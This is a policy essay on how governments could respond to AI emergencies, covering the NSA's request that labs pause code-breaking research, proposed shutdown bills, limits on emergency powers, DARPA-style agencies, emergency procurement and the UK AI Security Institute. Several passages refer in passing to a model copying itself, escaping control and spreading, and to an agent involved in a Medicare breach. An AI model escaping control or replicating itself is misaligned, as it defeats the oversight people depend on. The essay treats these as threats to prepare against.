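Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and most other internet traffic. In conversations that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of breaking cryptography. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it worried that China might steal the results.

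Accounts of what happened next differ. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had come to a near standstill in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI described restricting access to their findings and adding safeguards to their models, but did not mention a pause. They also endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

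If Reuters' sources are right, the request achieved a good deal. Three competitors stopped promising research without a court order or a new law, and the matter stayed secret for months. Meanwhile, the government could prepare its 2 December warning, which urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption that the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

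It was not especially quick, though, since the private conversations began in the summer and the first pause with a reported date came in October. A delay of months may be acceptable for a weakness that poses no immediate threat, but it is too long when a model is copying itself.

The companies also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They had raised the alarm themselves, and none of them would want the blame for breaking the internet's security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. A company would have much less reason to agree if asked to shut down its best-selling model or admit that it had lost control of a model. A request also has no effect on a foreign laboratory, or on someone running a downloaded model at home.

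Secrecy is another problem. The public has not seen a stated reason, an end date or a route of appeal for the pause, all of which an order under a well-written law would have. VandeHei writes that the NSA's unpublicised reviews of unreleased models are in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He still calls the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

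The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. According to Reuters, the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant findings and require government security clearances for sensitive work. It might then be tempted to leave a weakness unrepaired so it could use it for spying, when everyone else would want it fixed. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

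### Who would hold the proposed powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the UK government could not intervene properly in an AI crisis. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises the formal powers the centre proposed for an AI bill, and TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency* suggests that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies could copy them. TechRound describes a narrower proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by 11 MPs, to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

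The most detailed bill in Washington is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) explains how its orders would work. A rival bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026). In October, the news site Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) covers the reaction.

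California's recommendations followed on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A day later, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | What officials could do | Trigger | Who would decide |
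|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK) | Obtain information, direct companies, restrict access to models | An AI crisis | The government |
| Sobel amendment (UK) | Shut down data centres or AI systems | "Catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life | Secretary of State |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
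| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Order a company to take emergency action | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on the government's evidence |
| California's recommendations | Order an immediate shutdown | An emergency | The state |
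| SAFE AI Act outline (US) | Stop a dangerous model | "Serious and immediate danger" | The federal government |

None of these is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on another draft in September, which would also override state AI laws. California may act first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

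If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act unchanged, two departments would have overlapping power over the same model. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by making the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The NSA could presumably still ask a company to pause, but it would find it harder to order the company to do so.

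The wording of triggers for emergency powers has received less attention than the powers themselves. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" require judgment, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret them under pressure. Disagreements over definitions can also stop a bill from passing, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such details have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

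The FRONTIER Act is more precise. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident, which is almost the same as New York's. The harm must come from a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes while poorly supervised, or escaping control. The risk must also be present or impending, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. New York's reporting law, by contrast, counts a loss of control only after death or injury.

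But a number can give a false impression of certainty, because nobody could calculate on the first evening after an escape whether 50 people were in danger. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a smaller model might still do serious harm if criminals had modified it. The bill's system of independent evaluators is also slow for an emergency. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, which is longer than the 52-hour time budget set out earlier.

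If every power had the same trigger, officials would have to wait too long to use the mild ones or could use the harsh ones too early. A credible report of an incident could be enough to justify an order to save logs. To restrict access, officials might need signs that the model had acted outside its permitted environment, such as logins to another organisation's computers. Only the harshest powers would require a finding of imminent catastrophe. How much evidence that finding should require depends on the harm a mistaken order could do.

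### Keeping emergency powers temporary

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to prevent this by making each declaration expire after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a presidential notice. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes need the president's signature, so a president can veto an attempt to end an emergency, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each house. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

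Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed the opposite arrangement in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The government could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman took the idea from South Africa, whose constitution requires 60% for every extension after the first.

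Under present law, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 US senators, because the other 66 cannot override a veto. At the top of Ackerman's scale, 21 opponents could end it. This protects a minority that the government might be targeting, but it also lets a small party end a power the country still needs, perhaps as a bargaining move over something unrelated. For AI, the rule suits a general state of emergency better than an order against one model, because such an order may need to last as long as the model is dangerous.

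Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has tighter limits than the American law. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Courts can overturn them, and ministers cannot use them to ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. The 30-day limit is the weak point, because ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire. Parliament would have to approve the new ones too, but a government with a large majority could win that vote every month.

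The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last 45 days and its final orders 90. The Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding, and would have to lift any order once the risk had passed. Congress would receive a copy of each order and a report on the power twice a year. These limits are useful, but the official who issued the order would also decide whether to renew it. Requiring a vote of Congress after the first renewal would correct this without slowing the initial response.

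Research across countries suggests that such limits matter. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely during a state of emergency than outside one. This figure probably overstates the effect of emergency powers, because the crises that lead governments to declare emergencies can themselves damage democracy.

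In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffered more where constitutions made it easier to declare an emergency. In natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave leaders more emergency power, the opposite of what they had expected. They thought the most plausible explanation was that some governments used disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. These countries may also have been badly governed in other ways, so the result does not prove that emergency powers cause deaths. But it does not support the common belief that governments respond better to emergencies when they have more power.

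Although an order against one AI model is much narrower than the emergencies in these studies, a power to shut down data centres is not, because the same buildings may hold newspapers' websites and opposition parties' email. A government could abuse this power to silence critics shortly before an election. The law could reduce this danger by requiring each order to name the model and the computers running it, and by forbidding officials to cut off anything else unless they cannot separate it from the model.

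### Whether a court would be too slow

Supporters of a fast response object that judges need time, evidence and arguments from both sides, while an escaped model may spread within hours. This objection applies most strongly to Anthropic's draft, because it would require the government to convince a court before blocking a model.

The delay depends on how well the court has prepared. If harm doubles every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, taking a day to find a judge with the right clearance and explain the case would extend the 52-hour budget to 76 hours and make the harm four times as great. If a trained judge were on call and ruled within two hours, the harm would be only about 12% greater. England's High Court already has a duty judge available at night, and American federal courts can issue temporary orders on the day they receive a request, sometimes without hearing the other side.

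A lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of time. The developer may hold most of the records, and it would benefit from withholding them if a court insisted on proof. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, officials would at least need a quick way to get the logs before going to court.

Orders can also take effect at once and go to a judge afterwards. Britain does this with urgent surveillance warrants, which a senior judge must approve or reject by the end of the third working day after a minister issues them. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance for national security but must apply to a special court within seven days. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to AI models. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately if the danger left no time for notice. The developer could then seek an expedited hearing, where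 the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

The bill limits the provisional order to 45 days, but the summary gives no deadline for the hearing. A company mistakenly ordered to withdraw its main product for six weeks could permanently lose many customers. A deadline of three working days, like the British one, would protect it better. The review should also start automatically, since a company that depends on government contracts may be afraid to ask for one.

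Reviewing an order later works only if somebody can still undo its effects. A developer can restore access to a model or restart its training within hours, but it cannot recover deleted weights, and a hospital cannot reverse the harm to patients from a data centre shutdown. For orders with irreversible effects, the law could require officials to call the duty judge first, unless waiting even two hours would put lives at risk.

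## Hiring specialists and buying quickly

Officials who order a developer to hand over its logs need someone who can read them. They may also need a secure computer to run the model on, and a contract that obliges a cloud company to supply one the same night. Getting all of this under normal hiring and purchasing rules could take months. Governments have found ways around those rules when they wanted research done quickly, most famously by setting up mission agencies such as DARPA.

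### How DARPA works

The US government founded what is now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. DARPA pays companies and universities for research that might give the American military a large advantage, and has no laboratories of its own. Nearly 100 of its roughly 220 government employees are programme managers, who oversee about 250 research programmes.

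A DARPA programme manager typically comes from a university, a company or a military laboratory, and leaves after three to five years. To start a programme, the manager must explain in plain language what it would achieve, how people do the job today, what is new about the approach, what it would cost and which tests would show whether it works. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, drew up these questions. The head of the manager's technical office and the agency's leaders decide whether to go ahead, without an outside committee. The manager then picks the research teams, visits them, and can take money away from a team that fails its tests. Most other research funders ask outside scientists to score proposals, and a winning team usually keeps its grant to the end.

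In 1998 Congress let DARPA appoint scientists and engineers from outside government without the usual civil service competition and pay them above the standard scale. DARPA also borrows staff from universities, which keep them on the payroll and take them back afterwards.

If managers stay four years on average, about a quarter of them leave each year. Their replacements know the latest technology, and a manager with a fixed leaving date has little to gain from continuing a failing project. The drawback is a steady loss of experience, which long-serving support staff only partly make up for.

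DARPA works quickly for a research agency, but too slowly for an emergency. In 2013 it promised Moderna up to $25 million to develop mRNA medicines, which no regulator had yet approved. That funding helped Moderna produce a COVID-19 vaccine seven years later.

### What the evidence shows, and why copies struggle

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, reduce the ARPA model to two elements: administrative flexibility, such as freedom from normal hiring rules, and programme directors' authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits a fairly narrow kind of problem, in which the research serves a definite mission, the technology is young enough to have most of its improvement ahead of it, and existing companies and funders are not developing it well. Tools for confirming that every copy of an escaped AI model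 has stopped would probably qualify, but ordinary network forensics would not, because established companies already sell it.

Evidence that the model beats other ways of funding research is thin. Its supporters usually cite DARPA successes such as stealth aircraft and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but nobody knows what another funder would have achieved with the same money. Researchers have better data on ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA that began work in 2009. In a separate study, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, two of the 2019 paper's four authors, found that ARPA-E's programme directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one was enthusiastic. A later study by Goldstein and others found that start-ups with ARPA-E money later patented at about twice the rate of similar companies, but had no clear advantage in business.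 Giving programme directors discretion seems to produce unusual research, but someone still has to turn the results into something people use. DARPA has a ready customer in the American military, while most agencies modelled on it have no equivalent.

Several agencies modeled on DARPA were not given the same freedom. Congress included one in the new Department of Homeland Security in 2002, but it never gained DARPA's independence from the managers above it. Germany founded its agency, SPRIND, in 2019 under ordinary budget and pay rules, and had to pass a law in 2023 to loosen them. The planners of a medical version, ARPA-H, copied more of the original. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* describes their proposal for limited terms and the flexibility to start and stop funding at a moment's notice. But a limited term does not protect anyone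 from being dismissed before it ends, and the agency's first director lost her job in February 2025, soon after the change of president.

### ARIA's exemptions

Britain gave its own copy, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), more freedom from the start. Parliament passed the law creating it in February 2022, and the agency's planned budget was £800 million. ARIA does not have to follow the public purchasing rules when it buys goods and services for its research, and it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its records.

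The second exemption drew most of the criticism. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) points out that very few public organisations have one, and that the others include the Queen and MI5. mySociety (2021) had earlier noted that DARPA is not exempt in the United States. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, in a statement published by Statewatch, called ARIA's exemption "wholly unjustified" because the Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and research interests. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, also wanted ARIA included, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

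Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small agency, but the business department refused to release the evidence behind the decision. The Information Commissioner ruled that the department could not withhold it (5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022)). Experts told openDemocracy that the material showed how weak the government's case was (*Revealed* (2022)).

Exempting an emergency body from the Freedom of Information Act would save almost no time. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, so a request cannot hold up an order that officials issue within hours, and the Act already lets them withhold material that would endanger national security. The purchasing exemption is more useful because it avoids at least five weeks of bidding and waiting. But it also removes losing bidders' right to object, so an AI body should have it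 only for purchases during an incident and should publish each contract soon afterwards.

### Three ways to buy quickly

DARPA was also the first part of the Pentagon to use "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allowed it to try in 1989. They are called that because they are not standard contracts or grants. The two sides negotiate terms from scratch instead of starting with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the long rulebook for American government purchases. A start-up can therefore work for the government without setting up a special accounting system or giving up rights to its inventions. However, the government can see less of the company's costs, and the public can see less of the deal.

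Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on these agreements. The federal auditors' report *COVID-19 Contracting* (GAO, 2021) counts $12.5 billion in such agreements across three departments in the first year of the pandemic, including $8.9 billion for vaccines. Officials took a median of 54 days from inviting offers to awarding a vaccine agreement.

The type of agreement cannot explain that speed by itself. In an earlier Pentagon sample, the median time for 11 other transaction agreements was nearly ten months, slightly longer than the nine months for 129 ordinary weapons contracts. The samples are small and the purchases differed, but the agreements were no faster in normal times. Moderna received $5.3 billion under ordinary contracts and delivered one of the first two American COVID-19 vaccines.

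GAO reports that in 2020 officials added four of the Army's five vaccine projects to an existing agreement. They let three companies start work before settling the total cost or the details of the clinical trials, and finished the paperwork two to five months later. The Army's senior purchasing official approved deals that would normally have gone to an under secretary of defence. Officials told Congress about each deal within a week of the award, instead of at least 30 days before, as was normally required. The health department borrowed the Army's staff and powers because its own purchasing staff could not handle the volume and had no authority to use these agreements for mass production.

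In the fastest deal the Government Accountability Office found, the Department of Homeland Security awarded $23 million in February 2020 for Covid-19 screening at airports and ports. It made the award without competition, within a day of learning what was needed. The contractor began work on a verbal agreement and signed a written one 24 days later. An AI body could buy help this quickly during an incident, but it would have little protection if the two sides later disagreed about the verbal terms.

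The records were also poor. The Pentagon made $7.2 billion of its awards through a firm that manages groups of contractors, and the federal database named that firm as the recipient, although nearly all the money went to five drug companies. The database did not label another $1.6 billion of agreements as pandemic-related. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly use of these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, but the Pentagon still does not know how many of its prototypes led to production. Ten of the 18 weapons programmes GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly to reduce the risk of overpaying.

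An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product before anyone knows whether it will work. Warp Speed used one for its first 100 million Pfizer doses, paying only if the regulator authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The buyer gives up the chance to compare finished products and prices. A government could encourage companies to build AI defences the same way, by promising to buy the first tool that finds a hidden copy of a model in a realistic test.

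Under a framework contract, a government chooses suppliers by competition before a crisis, agrees maximum prices and terms, and places orders when it needs something. This keeps more of the usual safeguards, but by the time of the crisis the prices may be out of date and the supplier may no longer be capable. The US health department signed a similar contract with Emergent BioSolutions in 2012 to keep vaccine factories available for an emergency. Warp Speed placed a $628 million order under it in June 2020. The following spring, workers at Emergent's Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of Janssen vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Signing early saved months, but regular inspections and a realistic trial run would have been worth a short delay.

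| Method | When the government commits | Safeguards it loses or weakens | Use in Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other transaction" agreement | During the crisis | Standard rules on cost records, competition and patents; complete public data | $8.9 billion for vaccines |
| Advance purchase commitment | Before the product works | Comparison of finished products and prices | First 100 million Pfizer doses |
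| Framework contract | Before the crisis | A new competition and a current check on the supplier | Emergent's factories |

All three methods also need experienced buyers. *Mission Possible* (Hockley, 2023), a paper funded by Moderna, describes a deal for a British research and vaccine production centre. The Vaccine Taskforce began negotiating the deal just before merging into a larger health agency, and finishing it through ordinary civil service processes then took another six months.

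### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The closest AI example is the taskforce on advanced AI that the British government announced in April 2023, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and given £100 million of funding (Computer Weekly). The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired what soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. He reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, much as Catherine Bingham had a direct line to the prime minister. The taskforce's job was to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, not to respond to incidents.

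When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The taskforce built this team without ARIA's exemptions. The department's most senior official still answered for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and new staff had to follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. A former senior official from the prime minister's office ran the taskforce day to day, and probably knew how to get quick answers from the rest of government.

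The table shows how the technical team grew. The figures come from the government's own progress reports and a ministerial statement.

| Date | Months after Hogarth arrived | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 8 | 23 |
| May 2024 | 11 | More than 30 |
| October 2026 | 40 | More than 100 |

In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives the figure for May. The hiring was fast for a civil service team, but at the same pace, a government that began recruiting after an AI incident would have only two dozen researchers eight months later.

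The taskforce's hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies paid much more and offered more prestige, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The AI Security Institute now adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000. Even so, some staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They joined for the work, the access to unreleased models and a sense of public duty. Some called it a "tour of duty", an attitude DARPA has relied on for decades.

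The New York Times reports that the institute has £360 million in government backing, but doesn't say over how many years. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

### What the institute could do in an emergency

The institute could help with verification. Its staff already look for dangerous behaviour in models, and they can work quickly. They broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after its announcement. In October 2026 they were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon before its release. They also have working relationships with the developers and British intelligence.

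But the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. If a company refused to hand over an agent's logs, the institute could only ask again or find another authority with the power to demand them. Developers also choose whether to give it access to unreleased models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister describes weeks of work with developers and the US government to "retain" that access (Narayan, 2026). A government should not have to start such a negotiation during an incident.

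Narayan also announced that the government was developing plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and called these "first steps". The statement does not mention reservists or a round-the-clock duty team. The institute is recruiting people who can control and investigate AI agents, but its notice concerns systems more than a year away. A small team can also depend heavily on a few people. Jade Leung, for example, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September, when she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She remains at the institute as a part-time vice-chair.

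Keeping two specialists on duty at all times would take 336 hours of work a week. A full-time employee works about 30 hours a week after allowing for holidays, illness and training, so the job would need about 11 people. The institute could spare that many from a technical staff of more than 100, though its research would suffer somewhat. A rota of people on call at home would need fewer.

### Why a responder cannot simply copy DARPA

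DARPA can tolerate frequent failures because a failed project usually costs only its budget. If an agency funds ten projects at £10 million each, and nine produce nothing but one is worth £500 million, the agency comes out £400 million ahead. But suppose a responder issues ten emergency orders. Nine prevent £50 million of damage each, while one wrongly shuts down a data centre and does £1 billion of damage. The country is £550 million worse off overall.

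Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why a mission agency's habits can be dangerous in a crisis. Although a DARPA manager should back a promising idea that most experts doubt, an incident commander would be reckless to ignore those experts before a shutdown. Frequent turnover is also riskier for a response agency, because the people who remember the last incident may have left before the next one.

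The emergency body could still use part of the model by setting up a small research arm, in which programme managers on fixed terms fund tools for detection and containment and stop the projects that fail. The incident commander should control only tools that have passed their tests. Even then, the body has to tolerate some failures during an incident. If it punished staff for every false alarm, they would wait too long before raising the next one.

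### What an AI body should arrange beforehand

Most of the preparations are cheap compared with a large standing force:

- **Cleared reservists.** The body should complete security checks before it needs anyone. The institute's recruits must pass a basic check before they start, but some roles need a higher clearance, and CISA's backlog shows that recruits can get stuck waiting for one. Each reservist also needs a signed release from their employer, a secure laptop, and a list of companies they cannot investigate because of past jobs or shareholdings. A test call every few months would show who actually answers.
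- **Access to models.** An agreement with each frontier developer should cover internal models, since the agent in the Medicare breach ran on one. It should specify how soon the developer will provide logs and a copy of the model without its usual safeguards, where government staff can examine them, and which engineer will help at night. It also needs legal force, because a company is most likely to regret a voluntary promise when its own model has caused the harm.
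- **Computing power.** Investigators may have to run many copies of a model to reproduce what it did, or use other AI systems to search millions of lines of logs. Expensive chips need not sit idle until then. The Frontier AI Taskforce helped to set up Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, as Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reported. Researchers could use such a machine on the condition that the emergency body can take over part of it within an hour. The body would also need some computers with no internet connection, and a framework contract with at least two cloud companies in case one of them is caught up in the incident.
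- **Authority to spend.** One official on each shift should be able to place orders under these contracts up to a fixed limit, say £5 million, without waiting for the finance ministry. An auditor could review every order within a month.

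## Keeping the body from being captured

An official who can place a £5 million order overnight without asking the finance ministry could place it with a friend. Capture can also happen without a bribe, when officials in a hurry trust people they or ministers already know. This happened when Britain bought protective equipment in 2020, and the public inquiry into the pandemic has since worked out how.

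### The High Priority Lane

In March 2020 British hospitals were running short of masks, gowns and other personal protective equipment (PPE). The health department set up a unit called the PPE Cell to buy more, and the government appealed to businesses for help. More than 15,000 suppliers made offers. According to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), officials sometimes handled more than 40 cases at once and at first tracked the offers in a single spreadsheet.

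Many would-be suppliers skipped the online form and wrote to ministers, MPs or senior officials, who forwarded the offers and often pressed the PPE Cell for updates. To limit the disruption, Emily Lawson, a senior NHS manager, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox with its own team. Officials called this the VIP lane and later the High Priority Lane, and it ran until May.

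Officials used looser criteria when they first sorted offers in the lane. Each offer had its own caseworker, whose feedback helped the supplier improve it, and the team aimed to contact suppliers within 24 hours. The offers then went through the same technical and financial checks as all the others. But officials generally considered offers out of date after two weeks, so an offer in the ordinary queue could expire before anyone had checked it.

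The team assumed that a credible person would recommend a credible supplier. But nearly two-thirds of the 33 referrers who gave the Inquiry relevant evidence had not checked the suppliers they recommended. One referred supplier, the fashion company Meller Designs, won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Its owner was a friend of the cabinet minister Michael Gove and had donated £3,250 to his 2016 leadership campaign. Gove's office forwarded the company's offers, and he asked his staff to make sure someone considered them. Procurement officials mentioned the connection in their documents. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence over the awards.

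Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 were connected to the governing Conservative Party. Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs also sent offers that went into the lane. Rachel Reeves, then in opposition, referred about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all. But ministers and their advisers were among the few people who knew about the lane at first, which gave their contacts an advantage.

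The table compares the lane with the rest of the PPE Cell's buying. The figures are Hallett's, except for the value and number of the other contracts and the share with quality problems, which are simple calculations from those figures.

| | High Priority Lane | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
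| Total value | £4.2 billion | About £4.4 billion |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 13 (11%) | 73 (28%) |
| Average price per item | Higher for each type of equipment | Lower |
| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Hallett concludes that suppliers in the lane were about 13 times as likely to win a contract, though the ratio is about 12 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Officials who worked on the lane remembered its offers as larger and more credible. They were right about the size, since lane contracts averaged about £36 million, against £17 million for the others. But the lane relied more on intermediaries, who add their own profit to the price.

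The comparison with manufacturers holds up despite gaps in the records. For 9% of the lane's contracts, the department does not know whether the supplier was a manufacturer. Even if all of them were, the lane's share would rise only to 20%, still below the 28% for other suppliers. The price comparison is weaker because it covers only 262 contracts and does not adjust for the date of purchase, although prices changed quickly and officials probably accepted lane offers earlier.

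The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026) published harsher figures, citing a claim by one of its members that lane contracts were three times as likely to fail as other contracts and had unit prices 80% higher. The coalition also says the lane took referrals only from the governing party's politicians, but Hallett's evidence contradicts this.

Governments across the UK wasted nearly two-thirds of the £14.9 billion they spent on PPE, and the lane cannot account for most of that waste. The UK government alone wrote off £9.9 billion of unused equipment, more than twice the value of all the lane's contracts. A larger problem was that nobody knew how much equipment hospitals already had, so buyers assumed they had none. Hallett still thinks it was better to buy too much than too little.

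Hallett found no cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts. She also found that the lane unfairly favoured some suppliers because of their connections, and that no government should repeat it. The bias came in at the sorting stage, before anyone decided on a contract. The High Court had already ruled the lane unlawful in 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) attributes the lane to a lack of readiness, not bad intentions.

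One chapter remains unpublished because of a criminal investigation. It concerns PPE Medpro, a company linked to the Conservative peer Michelle Mone and her husband, who both deny wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*.

### Conflicts of interest in the vaccine taskforces

The people who ran the vaccine programmes had much closer ties to the drug industry than most PPE buyers had to equipment makers. The governments chose them partly because of those ties.

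Catherine Bingham remained a managing partner of her investment firm, SV Health Investors, while she chaired the UK Vaccine Taskforce. Before confirming her appointment, officials examined all her activities that might cause a conflict of interest. She left a company's board and an advisory board for Oxford University's spin-out companies. Her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she held the post. One of the funds, which was publicly listed, stopped trading vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left the taskforce, which could have cost its investors money. Bingham told the Inquiry that everyone in the taskforce went through the same review.

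Some of her connections were personal. She had known the prime minister, Boris Johnson, since university, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Patrick Vallance, who helped bring her in, had supported companies that her firm created from research at GSK, his former employer. Her deputy, Clive Dix, had run two companies she had backed. The vetting could limit the financial conflicts but not open the selection of people to outsiders.

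The American arrangement was looser. Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, joined as a contractor for a fee of one dollar, so he did not have to follow the disclosure and divestment rules for federal employees. He had just left the board of Moderna, one of the programme's main suppliers, and held options on its shares worth about $12 million. After criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren and others, he sold the options and promised to donate to cancer research what they had gained since his appointment. He kept about $10 million of shares in GSK, which he described as his retirement savings, and promised to give away any increase in their value.

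That promise meant Slaoui could not profit from his shares, but he still had an interest in avoiding a loss. In July 2020 Warp Speed agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine. No public evidence shows that his shares affected the deal, and the two companies were among the world's largest vaccine makers. But it is harder for outsiders to check for such influence when a government hires its chief adviser as a contractor.

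### Why similar haste produced different results

Both the vaccine taskforce and the PPE Cell bought in a hurry, without open competition, and relied on personal contacts. One obvious explanation for their different results is the number of suppliers. The taskforce's specialists had around 190 vaccine projects to consider, while the PPE Cell had offers from 15,624 suppliers. In the Cell's first weeks, one or two people did the initial financial checks on British companies and could finish about 20 a day. At that rate, checking every supplier would have taken about 780 working days, or three years.

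The PPE Cell therefore had to decide which offers to look at first, but officials could have sorted them by quantity, price, delivery date, or whether the supplier made the goods itself, instead of by connections. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments bought PPE in the same world market without a VIP lane, and the Inquiry's expert on emergency purchasing found no equivalent in any other country. The devolved governments had far fewer offers to sort, though, so they were under less pressure to find a shortcut.

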